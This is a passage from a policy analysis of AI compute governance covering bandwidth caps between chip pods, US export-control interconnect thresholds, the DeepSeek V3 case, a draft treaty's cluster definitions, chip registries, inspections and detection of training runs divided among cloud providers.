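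Separate limits for upload and download would help with pods that write long answers. Under a download limit of 0.3 MB/s, the compressed update for the 671-billion-parameter model would take about 15 hours to arrive. Separate limits would help less with pods that read long documents. Any such limit also becomes less effective as updates shrink towards the size of ordinary inference traffic.

Another reply is that these methods need a strong pretrained model to start from. INTELLECT-2 began with QwQ-32B, and LoRA has nothing to adapt without an existing model. The extreme compression of updates also depends on this starting point. Hu and colleagues attribute it to small steps, low-precision numbers and the structure of a model that has already finished pretraining. Pretraining takes larger steps, so its updates should not compress nearly as well. A cap that blocks large pretraining runs would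 therefore still prevent developers from using such runs to create much stronger starting models.

How much safety the cap provides depends on which models already exist when it begins. The cap can't remove those models, and anyone can download the ones that companies have published. If further reinforcement learning adds only a few points to a test score, as in INTELLECT-2, slowing pretraining would slow most progress, but if it can turn an existing model into a dangerous one, the cap would come too late. INTELLECT-2 can't show which is true, because it was a short run on a model that had already had similar training.

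The most promising reply is to combine a cap with checks on what the chips compute. INTELLECT-2's organisers needed such checks themselves, because they could not trust the volunteers to run the right model. Their system, TOPLOC, worked as follows:

1. While writing an attempt, the worker recorded a short fingerprint of the model's internal results every 32 tokens.
2. A trusted validator ran the finished text through the correct model in one go, which can be up to 100 times faster than writing it.
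3. The validator compared the two sets of results. A different model, or a lower-precision copy, would produce results that did not match.

Recording the fingerprints slowed the workers by only about 1%. The validator could also check a random sample of attempts, since workers did not know which ones it would choose.

A verifier could use the same kind of check to confirm that an inference pod runs only models on an approved list. Reinforcement learning changes the model in every round, so the operator would have to seek approval for each new version or fail the check. The cap also slows the transfer of new parameters into the pod, and the check can detect that they have changed.

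Such a check would not reveal synthetic data, because the model that generates it doesn't change. To detect it, a verifier needs to know what the training pods are doing. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which operators record all the work their chips do. The verifier checks the record, partly by repeating some of the work, and then determines whether the unexplained chip-hours could be enough for a prohibited run. Operators would then have to declare both the training and the inference that produced the training data.

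These checks require much more from both sides than a cap does. A validator needs the model's parameters and the text it processed, so it has to work in a facility that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart consider difficult to arrange. An answer given to a customer can also be used later as training data, so correct records of the computation don't fully establish its purpose.

Checks only work on chips the verifier knows about, and inference can run on a wider range of hardware than pretraining. Kryś and colleagues point out that a single high-end Apple computer with 512 GB of memory can run DeepSeek-R1. One such machine generates text very slowly, but thousands could contribute attempts over ordinary internet connections. The training step still needs powerful chips, so the pods that update models are the most important to inspect.

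## Interconnect limits in export controls

The closest legal precedent for a bandwidth cap is a United States export rule that limited the link speed of individual chips. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, began requiring a licence to send the most capable AI chips to China. The bureau used link speed as one of two tests for which chips needed a licence, but dropped that test a year later.

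### The 2022 threshold

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a licence only if it met both of these conditions:

- Its links could carry 600 GB/s or more to and from other chips. The figure adds up both directions and every input and output, except links to the chip's working memory.
- Its processing speed, in trillions of operations per second times the bits per operation, was at least 4,800. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second just reaches this.

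The bureau reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial. The link test also covered chips that a buyer could reprogram to reach 600 GB/s, so a seller could not avoid it by shipping a fast chip with a slow setting. The bureau used the highest speed listed in the manufacturer's manual or brochure, so nobody had to measure it.

The limit of 600 GB/s in total, or 300 GB/s in each direction, was far too high to restrict traffic between pods. Ordinary data-parallel training of Llama 3.1 405B needs about 1 GB/s per chip between pods, and the cap of 20 KB/s per chip discussed earlier is 15 million times lower than 300 GB/s. The rule affected the fast links inside a server, which carry traffic for tensor and expert parallelism.

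Since the licence requirement covered only chips that met both conditions, a manufacturer could avoid it by making a chip that failed either one. Nvidia lowered the link speed. Its A800 was an A100 with links of 400 GB/s instead of 600, and its H800 was an H100 with 400 GB/s instead of 900. Both kept nearly all of the original's computing power. The connection to the server's main processor also counts towards the total, adding about 64 GB/s on the A800 and 128 GB/s on the H800, so both chips stayed below 600 GB/s.

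The table uses Nvidia's published specifications. Processing performance is given in the units the export rules use, and link speed covers only the fast links between chips.

| Chip | Processing performance | Link speed | Memory bandwidth | Licence for China, 2022 rule | Licence for China, 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | 2,000 GB/s | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | 2,000 GB/s | No | Yes |
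| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | 4,000 GB/s | No | No |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 GB/s | 4,800 GB/s | Yes | Yes |

### How DeepSeek trained on slower links

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and described the work in a technical report in December 2024. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, a type that is hard to train over slow links. In most layers, each token goes to eight of 256 experts, and DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers. Every token therefore had to travel between chips many times during a training step.

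The engineers adapted the model, the software and the number format:

- They restricted each token to experts in at most four servers. A chip sends one copy of the token to each chosen server, and the fast links inside that server pass it on to the right experts. Without the restriction, a token could need up to eight servers.
- They scheduled the work so that chips compute on one part of the batch while data for another part is in transit. On each chip they reserved 20 of the 132 processing units for communication.
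- They sent tokens to the experts as 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which halved that part of the traffic.
- They saved enough memory to train without tensor parallelism. In a 2025 paper on V3's hardware, DeepSeek's engineers say they avoided it because of the H800's limited link speed.

DeepSeek's pretraining run on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.66 million chip-hours, or about 54 days on the whole cluster. It used about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, assuming six operations per active parameter per token. DeepSeek has not published the same run on H100s, so nobody outside the company can say how much time the slower links added. The links evidently did not prevent DeepSeek from training a competitive model, but working around them took engineering effort and required using some processing units for communication instead of training.

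This case is weak evidence about a cap between pods, although it is often taken to show that limits on links don't work. DeepSeek's servers exchanged data over a normal cluster network at 50 GB/s per chip in each direction, which the export rule did not restrict. That is 2.5 million times the cap of 20 KB/s per chip. DeepSeek's engineers also kept their chips synchronised at every step, so they did not need methods like DiLoCo. The case is better evidence that a cap needs a large safety margin. Engineers can adapt in this way to a limit that halves link speed, and a cap has to be lower by several orders of magnitude before clever scheduling stops helping.

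### Why the government dropped the test

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) removed link speed from the main definition of a controlled chip in a rule that took effect that November. It had learned that some chips outside the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". In one reply to public comments, the bureau still refers to keeping the link-speed test, but the revised thresholds do not include it.

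The new rule uses total processing performance, which is close to the old measure of computing speed, and performance density, which is that figure divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip falls into the strictest category if its total processing performance is at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a performance density of 5.92 or more. A lower category covers somewhat weaker chips, which exporters could send to China if they notified the bureau and it did not object.

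The density test is meant to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips into a powerful system. If a manufacturer cuts a chip in half, each half has half the performance but the same density, so the rule may still cover it. The bureau thus assumed that buyers could connect small chips this way, and it no longer relied on slow links to prevent it.

Both the A800 and the H800 now needed licences. For its next China chip, the H20, Nvidia cut computing power instead of link speed. The H20's processing performance of 2,368 is just below 2,400, where the lower category begins for chips of its density. Because the rule no longer limited link speed, Nvidia could give the H20 the full 900 GB/s, more than twice the speed of the H800. The H20 also had more memory bandwidth than an H100, which helps inference because a chip must repeatedly read the model's parameters from memory while generating an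 answer.

### From the H20 to linked data centres

Link speed briefly became a criterion in export controls again in April 2025. Nvidia disclosed that the government now required a licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government set this requirement in a letter to the company and did not publish a new threshold. It began granting licences for the H20 that August.

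In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption of denial for applications to export some stronger chips to China. The bureau now reviews these applications case by case if the chip's processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify.

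This test sets no limit on a chip's interconnect bandwidth. The 2022 rule did the reverse, counting links between chips but not links to memory. The H200 has faster links between chips than the A100, which the 2022 rule was written to stop. The applicant must still report the chip's interconnect bandwidth, and an independent laboratory in the United States must confirm the reported specifications on a sample from each shipment.

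Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, cite an estimate that the policy could let Chinese buyers buy nearly a million H200s. They also see no settled aim behind the controls, which could be meant to cap China's capability, slow its growth, or only shape how it develops. The choice of criterion depends on the aim, because limits on interconnect mainly hinder large training runs, while limits on memory bandwidth mainly hinder inference.

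Sales under the policy have since stopped, at least for now. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October 2026, but said on 17 November that it was no longer shipping them. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China.

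A rule released on 16 November 2026 takes connections between data centres into account. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for chips going to any data centre in the world that will give companies from China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of processing performance. The total includes access through "linked data centers", including those linked digitally. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s.

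At the speed assumed in earlier examples, 750 H100s would perform about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, roughly half the estimate for GPT-4's training. A customer who rented that many in each of ten data centres could reach nearly 10^26 FLOP in a year if the sites trained together without losing efficiency. With Covenant-72B's methods, each site would need an upload speed of at most about 2.8 Gb/s, which a business internet connection can provide. A rule that counts only dedicated fibre as a link would therefore let the customer stay below the threshold at every site and still train one model across all ten, while a rule that counts any internet connection would treat nearly all the world's data centres as linked.

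Tang and Tran describe the same problem for limits on cloud rental. Members of their expert group pointed out that if someone can split a run across about ten clusters, a monitoring threshold has to be about a tenth the size of the run it is meant to catch. Providers would then have to look more closely at many ordinary customers and compare activity across accounts.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that a US executive order of October 2023 required reports on clusters with more than 10^20 operations per second and networking above 100 Gb/s. The order, which the government revoked in January 2025, only required reports. Its 100 Gb/s threshold is also too high today, since all the pods in Covenant-72B's run exchanged updates over much slower connections. A regulator who wants to define linked data centres by connection speed would need a far lower threshold,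 the same one a bandwidth cap needs.

### Easier licences for restricted chips

In the 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security also asked for ways to exempt chips that could not join large training runs, which would reward manufacturers for limiting their chips. Its example was a product with up to 256 AI chips that could communicate freely with one another. Data transfer between the product and anything outside it would be capped at 1 GB/s in at least one direction. RAND's fixed set, published three months later, works similarly.

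The bureau wanted to allow small and medium-sized training while blocking the largest models. It asked for designs that would be hard to circumvent, and for information on their cost, how long they would take and the likely demand. The bureau did not adopt the exemption in that rule, but its request is still the closest American export policy has come to a bandwidth cap.

A limit of 1 GB/s looks loose now, though it would have been strict by the standards of 2023. In ordinary training of Llama, a set of 256 H100s would need at least 131 GB/s in each direction. With Covenant-72B's settings, the same set would upload at no more than about 120 MB/s, so a limit on outgoing data would not slow it. A limit on incoming data would have slightly more effect. With twenty such sets, each would need to download between 1.1 and 2.3 GB/s, so the run might take up to twice as long.

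The proposed limit could have been much lower. At 20 KB/s per chip, text inference on 256 chips needs about 5 MB/s, or 1/200 of the limit. The size of the set is also a problem, because at the speed Lucid Computing assumes for its newer rack, 256 chips could match the computation used to train GPT-4 in seven or eight months without help from chips outside the set.

In rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Tao Burga of the US think tank Institute for Progress sets out how such an exchange could work in law. When he wrote, a company in many countries could import up to 1,700 H100s or their equivalent each year without a licence. Burga would lower this limit to 200 in countries where he considers smuggling a risk, but restore it to 1,700 for chips with a new "High Security" certificate. A manufacturer could earn the certificate with a feature that reports roughly where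 a chip is, or with one that makes a misused chip much less useful. Burga's examples of the second kind are fixed sets and restricted bandwidth.

His draft rule is more flexible than a permanent cap. It would require performance to fall sharply, for instance through slower links, especially when someone moves the chip to a forbidden country. A buyer who keeps the chips in permitted countries might never notice the limit. The scheme therefore depends on knowing where the chip is, and the link limit becomes a penalty for smuggling.

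Burga's argument is based on incentives. A ban has to cover every country through which smugglers might pass, so American companies lose honest customers, who are encouraged to buy elsewhere. A ban also has no effect on a chip once it has been smuggled. If safer chips are easier to sell, manufacturers have a commercial reason to develop them, and the government doesn't have to specify the design. Fixed sets seem well suited to this approach, because a smuggler who obtained a few chips from different sets could not combine them into a fast cluster.

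Rules of this kind have some precedent. In 2016 the bureau exempted sensitive technical data from normal export restrictions if the owner encrypted it to a set standard. Burga reports that all the major American cloud companies now offer services that meet this standard. More recently, the bureau made one type of authorisation for data centres conditional on showing that the chips had not left the approved country.

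### Objections to the exchange

The objection most specific to networking limits is that training methods are making them less useful. According to Ansari, Ramiah and colleagues warn that rapid progress in distributed training makes the long-term value of such limits increasingly questionable. As evidence, Ansari cites companies that had trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over the internet. Covenant-72B has since far exceeded that size.

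The objection is strong against the 1 GB/s proposal, as the figures above show. It is weaker against a limit set just above what inference needs, which would greatly slow even Covenant-72B's methods. But an export rule has a particular weakness, because its limit is fixed once the chip ships. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. A limit built into a chip designed today would therefore have to work against the training methods of the early 2030s.

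Burga's scheme also involves relatively few chips per buyer. A company with 1,700 H100s could match the computation used for GPT-4 in about a year if all the chips worked together. Dividing them into sets of 128 would produce 13 sets, so the limit could slow joint training by a factor of 13 at most. Covenant-72B's training already used more groups than that. A bandwidth restriction would therefore constrain a large buyer, or a smuggler who collects chips from many small buyers, more than any single customer under this exception.

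Ansari considers limits built into the chip speculative and limits in the surrounding infrastructure achievable in the near term. He also says nobody has calculated what bandwidth would prevent the largest training runs while permitting legitimate high-performance computing. Scher and Thiergart have made such a calculation for AI inference, but nobody has made one for scientific computing.

Tampering is harder to prevent under export controls than under a treaty with inspectors, because the buyer holds the chips unsupervised. Burga accepts this and would not offer certified chips to China or Russia, since a determined state could defeat any of the features. He would have manufacturers prove their features are secure by paying outside experts to attack them, because the bureau lacks the staff and money to do the testing. His scheme only tightens the rules for uncertified chips, so if someone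 broke the security features, buyers would have no more access than they had before the scheme.

The January 2026 policy already requires laboratories to confirm interconnect bandwidth before export, so they might also be able to check certified chips. They could test whether a set of chips rejects an outside chip and whether the set's limit holds under load, but they could not check what happens to it after delivery.

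The proposal also needs a new legal basis. The exception that Burga wanted to amend was part of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government has now formally rescinded, according to the Legal 500 account of the November 2026 rule. The new licences for data centres abroad could offer the same bargain. An operator might get approval more easily if its chips came in fixed sets, or if it could show that its sites can't exchange enough data to train a model together.

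Buyers may refuse chips with interconnect limits. Tang and Tran warn that each new layer of monitoring gives a country more reason to rely on its own chips, which reduces American influence over how it uses them. They describe reports that Beijing sometimes allows foreign chips only if the buyer also purchases Chinese ones. A deliberately limited chip would be harder to sell against an unrestricted rival, even if the rival were slightly slower.

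The stated purposes of the export controls go beyond preventing large training runs. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security listed surveillance, military decision-making and the design of nuclear weapons among its concerns. A restriction on outside bandwidth would not interfere with a finished surveillance model, which can run on a single fixed set of chips. Exporting chips with this restriction makes sense for countries where the worry is that chips will be smuggled or pooled for a very large training run, but it does not help where the government objects to what the buyer would do with inference.

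## Caps in treaties, and sites that nobody has declared

A treaty could apply a cap to chips that export controls don't cover, including those a country makes and keeps at home. But inspectors can only apply the cap to chips they know about. The sixth premise in the case for caps is that the cap covers all the chips that matter, which gets harder to achieve as the prohibited training run gets smaller.

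*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a very low limit on training compute. Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), want to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans until researchers know how to do it safely. Under their draft agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China prohibits new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22 FLOP. DeepSeek's V3, at about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, would have been over the limit.

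A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and published many of them. Governments can't recall the published ones, so the draft tries to prevent large modifications instead.

Each country would have 120 days to move every sufficiently large group of AI chips into declared facilities and to register where the chips are, how many there are and how they are connected. Inspectors would then check how the owners use them. For this, the draft provides for restrictions on bandwidth and latency between chips, as well as cameras, on-site inspectors and repeating some of the declared work. It leaves the bandwidth and latency figures to the coalition's technical staff.

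Under a cap, pods in those facilities would have to be even smaller than the 80 H100s calculated earlier for this limit. Scher and colleagues assume that chips train with 8-bit numbers at half their top speed, and at that rate 32 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in a year.

### What counts as one cluster

The draft requires owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. They cost around $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. This threshold suits the limit for new models better than the limit for existing ones, because 16 H100s could perform 10^23 FLOP in 73 days without exchanging data with any other site.

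The rule also has to define which chips to add together. Otherwise, the owner of 10,000 chips in one hall could describe them as 1,250 separate servers. The draft treats chips as one cluster if any of the following is true:

- They are in the same place.
- The total bandwidth between their servers is more than 25 Gb/s.
- They are "networked to perform workloads together".

The location test covers three eight-chip H100 servers in one building, even if no cable joins them. Inspectors can apply the test by looking around the building. An operator can't avoid registration by capping the links between pods, since the pods still share a location. But the draft does not define how close together chips must be, so the parties would have to decide whether two buildings on a campus count as one place.

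The bandwidth test treats separate sites as one cluster if a fast link connects them. Two offices a few kilometres apart with 12 H100s each do not have to register, but if they share a 100 Gb/s fibre, they become one cluster of 24 chips and both have to. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the threshold is 25 Gb/s because that is slower than the links between AI servers but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre, so ordinary people would not break the rule by accident.

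The test of whether chips work together covers joint training at any speed, which is the agreement's main concern, but it is also the hardest test to apply. An inspector who finds a few servers in an office can count the chips and look at the cables, but neither will show whether the servers are part of a larger training run, and the owner can deny it. As MIRI concedes, the draft already prohibited joint training between small sites, but that prohibition may not be enforceable.

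### Why bandwidth makes a poor boundary

Covenant-72B's groups needed at most 240 Mb/s on average, about a hundredth of the draft's 25 Gb/s threshold. That threshold would be reasonable if joint training always required sending a full gradient at every step.

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) found in simulations that small, separate sites on ordinary internet connections could together exceed existing compute thresholds. This would cost more than using a single cluster, and the cost rises steeply at very low bandwidth. The general finding is consistent with Covenant-72B, but the costs are uncertain because Rahman estimated efficiency losses from experiments with at most 16 groups and models of at most 16 billion parameters, then extrapolated well beyond both.

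Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem, because a threshold low enough to block the newer training methods would also cover ordinary internet connections. Rahman cites April 2026 figures that put the average American connection at 310 Mb/s for downloads and 57 Mb/s for uploads. Under such a threshold, two unrelated companies with one AI server each would count as a single cluster because both were online.

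The draft's wording already allows such a reading, because it adds up the bandwidth between all the servers, and 100 offices with average American connections have a combined download speed of 31 Gb/s. Scher and colleagues clearly don't intend this, since they chose a figure they thought no ordinary connection would reach. A final text would have to state whether the 25 Gb/s applies to each site's link or to the total.

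Bandwidth is much more informative inside a declared data centre, because the verifier knows what the chips are supposed to be doing. A pod that only answers questions in text needs about 20 KB/s per chip, so the cap can be set just above that. An office connection also carries video calls, backups and all other staff traffic. At 20 KB/s per chip, an office with 16 chips would have 2.6 Mb/s for all of these uses, less than 1% of the average American download speed.

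### Two places for a cap

Rahman thinks capping internet connections is impractical, partly because an owner with hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of chips at a site can easily afford a better connection. There are also too many broadband customers to audit, and he considers holding everyone's connection far below present speeds politically unacceptable.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin took a favourable view of caps between servers after their July 2026 prototype. Their view is compatible with Rahman's because the two concern different sites. Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume an operator that has declared its chips and agreed to a limit, so the verifier knows which links to measure, and limiting them affects nobody outside the data centre. Rahman considers sites that nobody has declared, where the verifier doesn't know which of many millions of connections to limit.

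Both pieces of work come from MIRI, and Scher advised on each. Their conclusions are compatible, but neither is an independent check on the other.

If both are right, a cap in declared data centres makes undeclared chips more valuable to anyone who wants to break the agreement, because a developer that can't combine its declared pods has to find other hardware. The cap's effectiveness then depends on how well the search for that hardware works.

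### How small a cluster governments could find

Scher and colleagues estimate when governments would manage to register clusters of different sizes. The table compares those estimates with how long each cluster would take to perform 10^24 FLOP at the speed they assume.

| Size of cluster, in H100s | Time to perform 10^24 FLOP | Expected registration after the agreement starts |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
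| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

These estimates conflict with the draft's own deadline. Countries are supposed to register every covered cluster within 120 days, but the smallest ones are expected to take until the second year. A cluster of 1,000 chips or fewer would be registered at about the time it could finish a prohibited run by itself. That leaves no margin if several unregistered clusters can train together.

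Large clusters are easy to find because they use a lot of power and give off a lot of heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. At those sizes, satellites and electricity records are little help, so governments would have to rely on sales records, interviews and visits.

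The right threshold also falls as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. To keep the same protection, the 16-chip threshold would have to fall to about five chips after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. The draft therefore restricts research as well as hardware, including research on training methods that would let developers work outside monitored facilities.

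A research ban of this kind would help a cap, because every improvement in low-communication training narrows the range in which the cap can be set. The ban could not withdraw DiLoCo or the methods behind Covenant-72B, which are already public. But companies would have less reason to improve them if nobody could legally train a large model.

### Registries

Rahman rates several ways of dealing with undeclared sites. The ratings are his judgements, and he recommends only the last four measures.

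| Measure | Against companies and private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caps on internet connections | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory threshold | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |

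A chip registry records who owns each chip and where it is. Under the draft, countries would update their registries at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had seen them destroyed, so that nobody could report a chip as scrap and keep it.

New chips are easier to track than old ones, because a handful of companies make nearly all of them and a registry could follow each chip from the factory to the data centre. A registry that included 99% of the 20.2 million old chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate would leave out about 200,000. If those were as fast as H100s and could all train together, they would perform 10^27 FLOP in about two months.

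In practice, an owner could hardly gather 200,000 chips in one place unnoticed, but the calculation still supports Scher and colleagues' argument that the danger depends on the absolute number of missing chips, not their share of the total. They also think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, which would be missing from any register based on official sales.

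Location checks would make a registry harder to deceive. A trusted server sends a chip a message that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. At the speed of signals in fibre, a chip that replies within one millisecond can be at most about 100 km away. A chip that stops replying would prompt an investigation. However, most existing chips lack the software for these checks, and their owners could refuse to install it.

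Rahman also suggests that fixed sets would block the communication DiLoCo depends on. That is too optimistic if the sets restrict only high-speed links, since DiLoCo was designed to work without them. To block DiLoCo, the limit on outside traffic would have to be close to what inference needs.

Joint training across many sites wastes some computation, so it takes more chips than the same run in one cluster. A chip registry is therefore more useful against joint training, because more chips would have to be unaccounted for. A registry also makes the cap easier to check, since inspectors can compare the serial numbers in a pod with those in the registry.

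### Memory thresholds

The original draft measured clusters only by computing speed. After Rahman's work, MIRI added memory, so a cluster is now covered if it exceeds 16 H100s in either computing power or fast memory (1,280 GB).

Memory matters because each group in a DiLoCo run has to hold a full copy of the model. A group with 1,280 GB can hold a model of about 80 billion parameters. Some chips have more memory for their speed than others, so under the old rule an unregistered group could hold a much larger model. Under the new rule, a developer has to train a smaller model or split each copy between sites, and splitting the copies loses most of the savings from low-communication training.

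MIRI's two accounts of the benefit differ on cost. In April 2026, MIRI reported that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a very large model. In May, Rahman put the increase at roughly 50% for a run of 10^25 FLOP. In both accounts, the number of sites rises about fivefold. The extra sites probably matter more than the money, because each one is another place where someone might notice something suspicious.

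Rahman expects the memory limit to affect few ordinary owners, since a typical eight-chip server has 640 GB. That is true of H100 servers, but a server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips has 1,536 GB and also exceeds the limit on computing power. As universities and smaller companies replace their hardware, owners of a single server will have to register it and move it to a declared facility. The parties could raise the threshold to spare them, but that would let larger models go unregistered.

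### Inspections and whistleblowers

Inspecting an undeclared site requires a reason to suspect it. Under the draft, a country could request a challenge inspection when it has credible information, and the inspected country would have to grant access within 24 hours. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections per year.

A challenge inspection needs the consent of every member of the coalition's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, so either country could veto an inspection on its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this weakness by letting both countries run their own intelligence operations, and a refusal would itself look suspicious. But governments that most want to inspect each other would want a rule that doesn't let the inspected side block an inspection.

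Twenty inspections a year is also very few compared with the number of buildings that could hold a small cluster, so random visits would be useless. Inspectors need leads from purchases, intelligence or insiders. One successful visit could reveal other sites if inspectors found records of them. Rahman recommends inspecting suspected sites at the same time, since a run can continue after losing some of its groups.

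The more people know about an operation, the more likely it is that at least one of them will report it. If each person had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 18% with 20 people and 87% with 200. Real colleagues influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative, but an operation with many sites does need more technicians than one with a single building. Memory thresholds therefore work well with whistleblower programmes, because they push a hidden operation to spread across more sites.

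Scher and colleagues propose protecting whistleblowers from dismissal and prosecution, cancelling any confidentiality agreement that would stop them from reporting violations, and offering asylum to them and their families. They left out payments because governments might see these as bribes to citizens to betray their country. Rahman points to a US programme that pays people who report financial crime 10–30% of the resulting penalty. According to Rahman, the US Senate has also passed a bill that would apply the same approach to violations of chip export rules.

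None of this works as well against a state. A government can choose people it trusts, house them on a military base and punish anyone who talks. It can also buy chips without leaving records that foreign investigators can obtain. Rahman rates no measure as highly effective against states, although he expects a combination to make a secret project detectable. A cap would not constrain a secret project, because the government would leave the hidden chips uncapped.

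### Runs divided among cloud providers

A developer might also rent chips from several cloud providers and keep each part of the run below the size that a provider has to report. In this case the chips are known, but nobody knows that the jobs belong together. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed detecting such divided runs as an unsolved problem.

Providers already have some of the information they need. As *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) points out, a customer who rents many chips with fast links between them is more likely than others to be training a large model, and the provider knows this from its billing data. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, turn this kind of information into a procedure:

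1. Each provider checks its customers' identities and records how much computation every job uses, how fast it runs and how much data it exchanges.
2. The provider marks a job as possible training if its total computation, its speed or the bandwidth between its servers is above a set level. It is meant to mark too many jobs rather than too few.
3. Providers report large jobs to a central body, using code numbers in place of customers' names.
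4. The central body adds up a customer's jobs that follow one another, as well as those that run at the same time and exchange a lot of data.
5. If the total is over the legal limit, someone investigates.

The procedure depends on each provider recognising training on its own chips. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recognised training with 98.2% accuracy in tests on nine types of Nvidia chip.

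Low-communication training makes the fourth step harder. Seferis and Fist argue that even a 1,000-fold reduction in traffic would leave plenty of it to detect, because an ordinary training job has no reason to exchange data with a job at another provider. They also doubted that such methods would scale, because the experiments they knew of used models of about a billion parameters or fewer. Covenant-72B, a far larger model, has since been trained with a 2,200-fold reduction. Their argument about unusual traffic still holds, but the central body would have to set its threshold lower than they had in mind. They accept that the procedure fails if the parts of a run exchange almost nothing, as when a developer trains specialist models separately.

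Identity checks are another difficulty, because the procedure totals each customer's jobs separately. Scher and Thiergart recommend assuming that jobs from different customers may belong to a single actor. The central body could look for data passing between large jobs regardless of who ordered them, but it would then need more information from the providers about where each job sends its data. Customers and governments may not want to share that information.

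A lower legal limit means that providers have to examine many more jobs. For a limit of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest that providers treat jobs of 10^24 FLOP and above as possible parts of a larger run. At $2–4 per chip-hour and the speed assumed in the draft agreement, a job of 10^24 FLOP costs roughly $560,000 to $1.1 million, so there are not many of them. With the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, the same hundredfold margin would mean examining jobs of 10^22 FLOP, which cost about $6,000 to $11,000. Many university groups and start-ups run jobs of that size. Seferis and Fist also assume that fewer than ten providers can run the largest training jobs, whereas far more could run a job of 10^22 FLOP.

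Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that customer checks and monitoring were developing too slowly to deal with training runs divided among providers, and that such runs would be difficult to detect unless providers shared information. Until providers share it, caps in their data centres would offer some protection, because a capped pod can't exchange updates quickly with chips at another provider, whoever has rented them. All the relevant providers would need capped pods.

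### Who would accept a cap

The United States and China would have to agree first. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that, as of mid-2025, neither was worried enough about the most advanced AI to stop developing it. They list the agreement's drawbacks, including lost benefits from better AI, the risk of leaking secrets to inspectors, and the end of America's technical lead. They suggest building up to it in stages, starting with sharing information and testing verification methods. A cap suits an early stage better than most of the draft agreement does, because two governments could try it in a few data centres and remove it afterwards.

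A government's view of a cap also depends on the alternative. Under the draft, owners must switch off any chips whose use inspectors can't verify, whereas a cap would let them keep serving customers. A cap might also be easier to accept in military and intelligence data centres, where the draft allows more automated checks and less access for foreigners. Counting bytes fits that approach, though someone would still have to inspect the cables. Other countries may object if the strongest powers get lighter inspections.

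How much a cap on links between sites would restrict AI developers depends mostly on what else the agreement prohibits. Several developers already train across sites. Kryś and colleagues give OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as further examples and expect the practice to spread. If an agreement bans all runs above 10^24 FLOP, the cap restricts these companies little further, since they could not have used the links for large training runs anyway. They would mainly lose some research and fast inference split between pods.

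Under a looser agreement, a cap between sites would be a much greater burden on companies. Suppose governments allowed runs of up to 10^28 FLOP but capped the links between data centres to enforce that limit. The cap could then prevent a company with ten medium-sized sites from carrying out a permitted run that a rival with one huge campus could complete. The first company would lobby hard against the cap. It could ask for exemptions for declared runs, but inspectors would then have to open the links and monitor the traffic.

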